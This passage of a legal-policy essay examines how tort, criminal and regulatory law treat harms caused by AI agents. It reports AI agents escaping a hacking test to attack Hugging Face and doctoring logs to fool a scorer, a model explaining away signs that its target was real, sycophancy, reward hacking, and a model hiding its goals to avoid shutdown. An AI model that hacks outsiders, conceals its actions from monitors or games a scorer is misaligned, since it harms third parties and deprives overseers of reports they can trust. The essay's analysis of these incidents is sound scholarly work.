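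The court rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources for themselves, The Decoder reports in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management. The court needed to know that Google's system had composed the sentences, but not why the system had got them wrong.

### Safer designs and proof of causation

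Even where motive is irrelevant, lawyers often have to investigate the mechanism. Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant alleging a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Automatic backups are a safer design whether the wholesaler's agent was confused, sycophantic or scheming. But if the alternative is a change in training, the claimant needs to know what in the training produced the behavior. Shapira and colleagues' work, for instance, suggests that a developer could lower the reward for endorsing a false belief. The bill would not require claimants to propose an alternative to a manifestly unreasonable design.

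Causation can be a greater obstacle. Suppose the chatbot's users would have suffered 20 serious injuries a year anyway, and sycophancy causes ten more. If nothing distinguishes the cases, there is a one-in-three chance that sycophancy caused any given injury. An injured person normally has to show that it more likely than not caused theirs, so all 30 would lose. The developer would pay nothing, although it had caused $50 million of harm that a $10 million fix would have prevented.

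The chat logs may show which users the chatbot encouraged and what they did next. The Directive also helps claimants, because once they establish a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect. Causation is simpler when an agent breaks into a company's servers, because the records show what it did there. A case about sycophancy may therefore be harder to win than one about a deliberate attack, but the difficulty comes from proving the effects and has little to do with the lack of a plan.

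### Whether a new mechanism makes a harm unforeseeable

A developer might admit that its agent hurt someone but argue that no one could have foreseen it because it happened in a new way. This is the most direct way the mechanism could excuse a company. For example, few people would have predicted in detail that agents taking a hacking test would attack an unrelated company to learn how to fool a scorer.

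Courts have found harm foreseeable even when it came about in a strange way. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a case in which a worker was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a room with an open flame. A rat with gasoline on its fur caught fire and ran back to the machine, which exploded. The court still imposed liability, because an explosion was foreseeable even if the rat was not. Abungu mentions a taxi that hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were moving the taxi away. The court found that death foreseeable too.

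Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the risk, because almost any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. Abungu, an affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, imagines an agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The family will describe the risk as an error by a scheduling agent that harms a patient, while the developer will describe it as an unforeseen interaction between a planning algorithm and that hospital's data.

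In most states, the judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, and the jury considers it when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu worries most about duty. In states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts when deciding duty, the developer's narrow description could end the case before a jury heard it. Abungu argues that judges in those states should treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable by its developer. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

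The argument for this change is that unpredictability results from developers' choices. Developers prefer complex models that perform well to simpler ones that people can understand. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own strategy. Being surprised by that strategy should therefore not excuse them from liability.

Abungu answers several objections. Companies do invest in making their models understandable, but they usually treat this as secondary to performance. The whole industry may build models this way, but courts have found that an industry's customs can fall short of reasonable care. The rule need not stifle innovation, because it covers only personal injury and careful developers can still defend themselves before a jury.

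The weakest step in Abungu's argument is the suggestion that developers could have chosen something more transparent, such as a decision tree, because no decision tree can hold a conversation or run a hospital's schedule the way a large language model can. But Abungu doesn't need a transparent substitute. A company that releases an agent knowing it can't predict the agent's behavior has foreseen that the agent may do something unexpected, and can limit what the agent can access.

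A larger gap is that Abungu leaves the question of remoteness as it is. A claim can fail for remoteness if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, and a developer will argue this when the mechanism is novel. Abungu trusts juries to treat both sides fairly, and the rat and taxi cases suggest that courts often look past odd details. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is similarly confident that existing rules are flexible enough for harms caused by AI.

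But a description as broad as "an AI system might hurt someone" makes everything foreseeable, so the test excludes nothing. A more useful description names the kind of harm and the situation that a careful developer would guard against. A developer that gives hacking agents a possible route to the internet can foresee an attack on outsiders without knowing anything about reward hacking. It is less clear that the maker of an early chatbot could have foreseen that the chatbot's agreement with users would reinforce their delusions. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it contends that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, but that argument concerns a person's hidden plan rather than an unfamiliar mechanism in the model.

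*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* takes the opposite approach to Abungu's. It accepts that AI makes unforeseeable errors and proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to track where the parts of their systems came from. Better records would be valuable under any rule. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior even with full access to the model and its training. If compensation depended on the reason, somebody would have to bear the loss when the reason was unknown, and injured people are the least able to discover it.

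Research into mechanisms can also make a harm easier to foresee. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that if invented legal citations are a calculable result of a model's architecture and input, they are a foreseeable engineering risk, and the model's opacity is a poor excuse. Reward hacking and sycophancy are also foreseeable, since researchers have documented them for years. A developer who tells a court that its agent was "only" reward hacking is describing one of the best-known faults in the field. A developer could more easily claim that scheming was a surprise, although AI companies have warned about that too.

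### What the company knew

Under the Directive's *state-of-the-art defense*, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not sufficient to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if others could have found the problem. The defense also depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be explained. A company that could have discovered that its chatbot encouraged delusions could not use the defense merely because nobody understood why. The relevant period can include the time the product remained under the manufacturer's control, which may be years for a model the company runs on its own servers. Member states can keep existing laws that deny companies this defense, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

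What the people who run a company knew matters most for *punitive damages*, which American courts can add to compensation to punish and deter. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, ask more simply whether a company knew of the danger and released the product anyway.

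The timing of a diagnosis can therefore affect how much a company owes. OpenAI publicly acknowledged GPT-4o's sycophancy after Adam Raine's death but before Alice Carrier's. If both families proved that sycophancy contributed to the deaths, Carrier's family would have stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew, although OpenAI could cite its rollback as an attempt to fix the problem.

VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to discourage candor, because honest warnings and internal studies become evidence that a danger was foreseeable. But developers need such studies to repair their models. Courts can reduce the incentive by asking what a careful developer *should* have known, so that a company gains little by not looking. They could also give a company credit for acting on an internal report, such as by delaying a release to fix the fault, and count the report against a company that ignored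 it.

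## Criminal law: why a guilty mind counts

A criminal court usually has to decide what someone was thinking before it can convict, while a civil court can make a company pay for a death without doing so. Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires its *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". People who find it reassuring that an AI system meant no harm are often reasoning as a criminal court would, but they oversimplify how criminal courts treat intention.

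### One death, four mental states

Suppose a human clerk at the wholesaler deletes the hospital's records, a medicine doesn't arrive, and a patient dies. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly adopted, defines four levels of mental state. The clerk's offense depends on which one she had.

| What the clerk had in mind | Level | Offense | Longest prison term in the original Code |
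|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the patient dead, because he was her rich uncle | Purpose | Murder | Life |
| She wanted to hide a theft, and was practically certain that the patient would die | Knowledge | Murder | Life |
| She realized that someone might well die, but wanted to go home early | Recklessness | Manslaughter | 10 years |
| The danger never occurred to her, though it should have | Negligence | Negligent homicide | 5 years |

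A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person is unaware of the risk but ought to be aware of it. In both cases, the conduct must depart grossly from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so criminal negligence is harder to prove than civil negligence. A reckless killing becomes murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. If the clerk had good reason to think the file was a duplicate, she committed no crime.

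The clerk who was hiding a theft had nothing against the patient, yet she is as guilty of murder as the clerk who wanted her uncle dead. Criminal law distinguishes intention from *motive*, the further reason for acting, and a harmless motive is rarely a defense. A student who knowingly breaks into a school's computer commits a crime even if he only wants a good grade. If a person had attacked Hugging Face only to pass a test, that motive might have earned a lighter sentence, but it would not have prevented a conviction.

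Criminal law can also treat people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided learning, which lawyers call *willful blindness*. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man named Jewell, who had driven a car from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he had not known what was in the compartment, but there was evidence that he had deliberately avoided looking. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. In a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court also required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

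Some crimes, called *strict-liability offenses*, require no guilty mind. In many places a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a minor is guilty even if the buyer looked thirty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rodents contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the contamination and had failed to, not that he intended it. His fine was $250. Legislatures mostly use these offenses for businesses that handle food, drugs and other things that can hurt the public, and the penalties are usually light.

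### Why intention counts, and for whom

One reason to punish deliberate harm more heavily is *desert*, the idea that someone who chose to do harm deserves worse than someone who caused it by mistake. Ward and colleagues' functional test can show that an agent acted for the sake of an outcome, but not that it can deserve anything. Many philosophers think desert also requires an understanding of moral reasons, and some would add a capacity to suffer. Desert applies to the people at a developer, but only for their own choices. An agent's scheming doesn't make them more blameworthy if they had no warning of it. But they may deserve blame for releasing an agent that does harm out of blind habit if they watched it do so in testing.

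Another reason is *deterrence*. The threat of prison can influence someone who is deciding whether to commit a crime, but has less effect on someone who doesn't realize she is committing one. An AI agent can respond to a threat in its prompt, but punishing it afterward adds little, because the next version learns only what its developer trains into it, and the developer can train it without a trial. Threats may also teach a model to conceal its goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model reasoned that admitting its goals would get it shut down, so it invented harmless ones.

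Developers are much easier to deter. Criminal penalties might work where civil liability fails. A developer worth $5 billion can't pay $50 billion in damages, but its executives could still go to prison.

Intention can also be evidence of future danger, because someone who kills on purpose has shown that she is willing to kill. This reason is the most likely to carry over to AI systems, since it is a prediction and doesn't depend on whether a machine can deserve punishment. Even with people, the evidence is imperfect. A drunk driver who wishes nobody harm may endanger more strangers than a woman who poisoned her husband because she hated him.

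Knowing an AI system's purpose is most useful for predicting how the system will respond to obstacles. Suppose copies of the wholesaler's agent encounter 10,000 error lists a year. One version deletes records out of habit 5% of the time, for a total of 500 deletions. Another deletes them to clear the list, but only when that is the easiest way, which happens 1% of the time, for a total of 100 deletions. The wholesaler then withdraws the agent's permission to delete. The habitual version stops deleting records, but the purposeful version gets around the restriction in half of its cases, such as by having another program do the deleting, and destroys 50 records. Counting deletions was the better guide to danger before the restriction, but the wholesaler needed to know the purpose to predict whether the restriction would work.

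In some ways, intention is weaker evidence of danger in an AI system than in a person. People have fairly stable characters, but a model's behavior can change with a sentence in its prompt, as Mythos 5's did after a reminder about scope. An innocent mistake is also less reassuring in a machine. A clerk who has confused two hospitals will probably be more careful next time, but every copy of an agent may confuse them again until somebody changes the agent.

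Courts rely on intention partly because they can't put a defendant in the same situation many times and count how often he does harm. Developers can do something close to that with a model. When the tests resemble real use, their results are better evidence of danger than a finding about what the model intended on one occasion. Tests are less informative about rare situations, or about models that recognize when they are being tested. In those cases, evidence of the model's purpose can help identify what to guard against, even if it would not be enough for a conviction.

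The same reasoning applies to companies. If a company released an agent despite knowing it was dangerous, that is some evidence of how the company will treat the next danger.

Finally, a conviction *condemns* what someone did. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." People might lose respect for courts that ignored this difference. A victim might find some comfort in a court's condemnation of an AI system, but we don't know how to verify whether the system can feel shame, and anger at it could distract from the people who deployed it. Condemning a company makes sense when its own people acted badly. A verdict implying that a company wanted a hospital attacked would be false if nobody there wanted that, even if the verdict deterred others.

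### Who could be guilty of an agent's crime

The easiest case is a criminal who uses an AI agent as a tool. Under the *innocent-agent doctrine*, someone who tricks a nurse into giving a poisoned injection is as guilty as if they had given it themselves. In a 2010 article, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for AI, and the first puts an AI system in the nurse's place. All the guilt comes from the person behind the system, so a court need not consider the system's mind. But the doctrine requires a guilty person who used the system to commit the crime, and the July case had none, because nobody at OpenAI sent the agents to attack Hugging Face.

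Hallevy's second model covers crimes that nobody ordered. He imagines an automatic pilot whose job is to protect a mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the system treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. Hallevy would hold the programmers liable if the killing was a natural and probable consequence of their work that they should have foreseen. If they were only careless, they would be guilty of a negligence offense. If they had designed the system to commit some other crime, they would be guilty of the killing as though they had intended it. That last rule is hard to defend, because it convicts people of an intentional crime for a death they should have foreseen but did not intend. The Model Penal Code rejected a similar rule for accomplices.

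Under Hallevy's third model, the AI system itself is guilty. It has knowledge if it takes in facts and processes them, and intention if it has a goal and acts to achieve it. Deletion would replace the death penalty, and a period out of service would replace prison. Much ordinary software would meet these mental requirements. The penalties are also questionable as punishment, since it is unclear that deletion harms the system. Withdrawing a dangerous system makes sense, but a developer or regulator can do that without convicting it.

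Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take punishment more seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on "hard AI crimes", harms that would be criminal if a person caused them but that nobody can trace to a person's fault. They suggest that punishing an AI system could deter the people behind it and show victims that society condemns what happened. They answer the objection that machines have no minds by noting that courts already convict corporations. They still advise against punishing AI, mainly because less drastic changes, such as requiring a designated responsible person for each system, could achieve much the same.

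The comparison with corporations also has a weakness. In a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the economist Shruti Rajagopalan points out that legal persons other than humans, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Declaring the agent a legal person would let a court name it as a defendant, but would not by itself provide a representative to question or assets to seize.

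The rules for corporate guilt work badly when an AI agent does the work. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The law attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company. If the company replaces the employee with an agent, there may be no guilty mind to attribute, even if the conduct is identical. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point at a Senate hearing. Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack, they would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

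Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, has proposed an approach to corporate crime that might close this gap. A court would treat the company as a single agent and infer its mental state from all the circumstances, such as its instructions, its safeguards and what its systems did. A jury might infer a purpose that no one at the company had, and shareholders would pay for it. Diamantis's supporters could reply that courts can already convict a company under the existing rule for one employee's crime, even if that employee ignored company policy.

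Sycophancy is more likely to raise the question of aiding someone else's crime. According to Forkast, a proposal in Florida would apply the state's law on aiding and abetting to AI and let the state judge systems by their words and actions. But an accomplice usually has to intend to help the crime succeed, so a shopkeeper who unknowingly sells a burglar a crowbar isn't one. A chatbot that agrees with a violent user because it tends to agree with users doesn't intend to help him, and its developer may know nothing about him. Judging the chatbot by its words alone would remove the distinction between intentional and unknowing help.

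### Agents that must obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want to prevent such crimes by requiring developers to design agents that obey the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever they expect this to help. Agents would have legal duties without needing rights, so they would not have to become legal persons. The paper answers critics who call AI a mere tool by saying that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

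Many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so an agent that obeys them needs some equivalent of knowledge and intention. *Law-Following AI* suggests that a court or regulator could presume an agent knows anything that someone entered into it during use. It could infer intent from the agent's instructions and training, or from its chain of thought. Tools for examining a model's internal activity might eventually help. O'Keefe and colleagues would probably let a fact-finder weigh all this evidence together, as Diamantis proposes for corporations. They don't claim to know which approach is best, but they think the choice should depend on what protects people, whatever the truth about machine minds.

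The Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it could be to establish what an AI knew. The model's input contained hundreds of signs that its target was real, and a statement that it had no internet access. If an agent knows whatever is in its input, Mythos 5 knew both that it was on the real internet and that it was not. In July, its chain of thought would have supported an acquittal, but Anthropic now trusts that evidence less. An agent could also evade a duty to obey the law by reasoning badly about the facts. For example, a model that persuades itself that everyone it deals with is simulated may conclude that it is breaking no law.

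O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ignoring the mental element and judging only the conduct, which avoids most of these problems. For example, an agent would comply with the law against deceptive business practices if it never made false or misleading statements to obtain someone's property, whatever it believed. This could be too strict, because an agent might pass on a falsehood from its own customer in good faith. They therefore suggest a softer rule as well, under which an agent breaks the law if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Both rules would let a regulator find a violation without deciding whether the model was sincere, though neither would stop a model from reasoning its way around the law.

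### A model that explains away the evidence

Of the four levels, purpose fits Mythos 5's actions well. It published a malicious package to get into other systems, and it kept working toward that goal over many steps. But there is no good evidence that its purpose was to harm a real organization. It usually described its targets as simulated, and in replays it did not publish the package when given a plain notice that its machine was on the real internet.

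Knowledge is harder to establish. A person knows that access is unauthorized if he is aware of the facts that make it so. If Mythos 5 had been practically certain that its targets were real, the plain notice should have made little difference. Willful blindness doesn't fit very well either, because Jewell avoided looking in the compartment, whereas Mythos 5 looked at the evidence and explained it away. Under the Code, the outcome would depend on whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation, and investigators have no reliable way to find out.

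Recklessness best describes some of the replays, in which the model wrote that its target might be real and continued. In a functional sense, it represented a risk and took it. But the Code requires *conscious* disregard, and nobody knows whether that word applies to a model. Also, the fact that a model wrote about the danger in one run does not establish that it was aware of the danger in another.

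Showing negligence doesn't require showing what the model believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, so an agent with its abilities could have recognized the danger. Investigators could even test many copies to measure what a "reasonable agent" would recognize, which no court can do with a reasonable person. A fair comparison would need copies with a workload similar to the original's.

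Some of these psychological terms can make a model seem too innocent or too guilty. "It thought it was in a simulation" sounds like an excuse, and for a person it might be one. In a crime that requires knowledge, an honest mistake is a defense even if it was unreasonable, so a hacker who is good at deceiving himself could be acquitted. A developer who applied the same principle to models would be most lenient with the one whose reasoning was most dangerous. "Recklessness" can make a model sound guiltier than the evidence shows, especially when Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep trying despite possible harm.

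Concealment can also be misleading. Prosecutors often treat a defendant's attempts to hide what he did as a sign that he knew it was wrong. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the Senate hearing that the July agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The concealment is good evidence that the agents expected the scorer to reject their work, but much weaker evidence of moral guilt, because hiding the cheating was also the way to get a good score.

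### The company that ran the model

Nobody has charged Anthropic with a crime over the incidents, and the known facts suggest a charge would be difficult. It planned to run the tests offline, so it seems to have had neither the purpose of attacking anyone nor the knowledge that its models would. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody was aware of a substantial risk and ignored it. Negligence is easier to argue, because people who run capable hacking models without the usual safeguards should make sure the models are offline. But failing to check a connection might not be the gross departure from reasonable care that criminal law requires.

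Even proof of negligence would not be enough to convict someone under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its ban on unauthorized access applies only to intentional access, and its offense of recklessly causing damage also requires that the access was intentional. According to Johnson, the Justice Department also tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current law for these hacks.

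OpenAI's position in July was somewhat different, because some of its staff already knew that agents had broken into a server or reached the internet. A prosecutor would want to know whether the people who let testing resume had understood this, and how fully. Some American courts have allowed prosecutors to combine what different employees knew, though others have been skeptical. Combining their knowledge could show that the company had the information, but not that anyone consciously ignored it.

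These incidents also make ignorance a weaker defense in later cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they might do it. After several incidents, in Kajunju's view, a company's state of mind in another one would be at least "knowing".

Suppose that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an unauthorized attack. A company that runs one agent can reasonably expect no attack. But Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. If those runs were independent, the company should have expected about ten attacks, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 20,000. An attack would then be practically certain, which is the Code's standard for knowledge of a result.

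But criminal courts seldom treat statistical certainty in this way. A construction company may be almost sure that someone will die over decades of building skyscrapers, but it isn't guilty of murder when someone does. The benefits of construction and the builders' precautions matter. A known rate of attacks is better evidence of recklessness, where a jury can consider whether the risk was justifiable and what the company did to reduce it. Kajunju's argument is strong as a claim that companies are now aware of the risk, but weaker as a claim that they know about each attack in advance.

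### The Senate proposal

Ohm and Painter testified on September 30, 2026, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at the hearing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. In the House, Representative Ro Khanna had also called for criminal penalties for AI companies earlier that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

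According to Roll Call, Ohm told the hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also proposed letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent's cyberattack harms them, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

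The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. According to a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or *should have known*, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

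"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be guilty without being aware of any danger. Leading developers would rarely dispute that they should have known, because they test their models' hacking abilities and often publish the results. Most cases would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. The prosecutor would not have to show why the agent attacked, or that anyone wanted it to. This would close the gap that Ohm described, but would also expose people to prison for carelessness. If courts interpreted "reasonable" as they do in civil cases, the standard would be lower than the gross departure from reasonable care that the Model Penal Code requires even for negligent homicide.

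The rule for operators is less clear. In 葉's account, an operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. In Roll Call's earlier description of Hawley's plan, users would be liable for reckless deployment. A prosecutor can prove an operator's recklessness with ordinary evidence, such as emails and ignored warnings. But if the law requires the agent to be reckless, the prosecutor may have to prove a machine's state of mind before proving what the operator knew about it.

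## Safety rules written around causes and rules written around effects

Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. A regulator can act earlier, for instance by banning a practice or making companies report warning signs, but its rules have to specify in advance which events they cover. A rule is mechanism-blind if it refers to an effect, such as a death, and mechanism-sensitive if it refers to a cause, such as deception by a model or a goal that nobody intended. Before anyone can apply a mechanism-sensitive rule, they have to work out what the model was doing.

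### Manipulation and serious incidents in the EU

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers a technique only if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

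The words "or the effect" mean a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behavior. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a chatbot that learned from users' ratings to flatter them, since nobody may have intended this. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example by gaming human feedback in training. Sycophancy can develop in a similar way, although flattery isn't always manipulation.

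A rule about effects still requires proof that the AI's behavior changed what the user did. Suppose a chatbot praises a man's plan to stop taking his heart medicine, and he stops. The regulator must show that he would have kept taking it without the praise, which is difficult if he had already made up his mind. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the chatbot praised the plan to win his approval or because it tends to agree with users.

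The Act's definition of a *serious incident* also depends on effects. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual limit is 15 days. The provider investigates further after reporting, so it doesn't have to explain the system's behavior first.

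Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and asks for a root cause analysis. They have to report an incident even if they haven't found its cause.

Reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*. Their study suggests that companies disclose little voluntarily. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

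### Deception as a trigger in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. For example, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

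The fourth kind requires no injury. The model must have used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased *catastrophic risk*. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior does not count. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

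This fourth category could warn the state about a scheming model before the model hurt anyone, which a rule based on injuries cannot do. But it didn't lead to a report on the attack on Hugging Face. On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law also didn't cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward.

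Sources disagree about why the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports them. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

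They were less sure there had been any deception, because the public reports in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the official had told the hearing that the threshold was not met, METR published an investigation that found some agents had altered their own records to fool the automated scorer. Lawyers could still argue about whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

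Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Experts who knew the facts would also disagree about whether it was met, as Cotra and Newport did about how alarming the attack was. If a reporting duty depends on settling such a dispute, incidents will often go unreported.

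Their main objection is that a developer must already know what happened to decide whether it has to report, although reports are supposed to produce that knowledge. They would still make deception enough to require a report, but developers would also have to report unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, and failures of safeguards. This would add little work under the current law, which requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. They would keep narrower triggers for more demanding disclosures.

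OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the state added a system for auditing AI that includes independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among what California must secure.

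### Three bills in the House

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced three relevant bills in the summer of 2026. None has become law, and all three will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, depends most on causes. Large developers would have to be able to shut down their models and would have 15 days to report a *covered incident*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a shutdown after such an incident. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The others require no damage:

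- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Investigators can often establish a concealed action from a system's records, but establishing a concealed intention raises all the difficulties of Anthropic's investigation. It is also unclear whether the part about goals covers reward hacking. If the wholesaler's agent deletes the hospital's records to clear an error list, its developer could say that it was pursuing the goal it had been given, by a forbidden method. The bill's examples of a loss of control include behavior contrary to instructions in a high-stakes setting, which suggests that forbidden methods can count. But the bill presents these as examples of pursuing an unintended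 goal, so the developer could still argue that the deletion was not a loss of control.

A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that an attack identical to the one on Hugging Face would therefore not appear to trigger the emergency power. Yet the sponsors cited that attack as a reason for the bill. This mismatch may be due to timing, since the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that a test stops being red-teaming once the agents escape that environment, but the bill does not attach this condition to "other structured testing".

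Moran's earlier bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has a much wider trigger. A developer would have seven days to report behavior "expressing that the model is attempting" to deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access, among other things. "Attempting" refers to a purpose, but the developer would have to report behavior that suggests that purpose even without proof of it. The developer would also have to report dangerous capabilities, even if the model had never misused them, and near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. The bill would exclude attempts seen in testing only if the evaluation was designed to elicit them, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act in use.

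Developers would have to report anything they knew about a behavior's cause and update the report as they learned more. Courts could not use a report as evidence against the developer who submitted it, though they could still use facts found independently. Lawyers would then have less reason to discourage candid internal studies.

The third bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It adopts SB 53's four categories but doesn't require death or injury for a loss of control or for unauthorized access to a model's weights. It excludes designed evaluations only in the deception category. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads it as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its testing sandbox. That reading seems natural, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the commentary recommends adding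 a definition.

The commentary also warns that the number of reports would fall whether a model had stopped trying to escape or tried only when nobody was watching.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power doesn't depend on the model's motives, but part of the definition of catastrophic risk borrows from criminal law. The definition covers risks from unsupervised cyberattacks and from conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it. Murder requires a guilty mind, so a regulator who took the comparison literally would have to imagine what that person had been thinking. The part about cyberattacks doesn't require the regulator to imagine anyone's state of mind.

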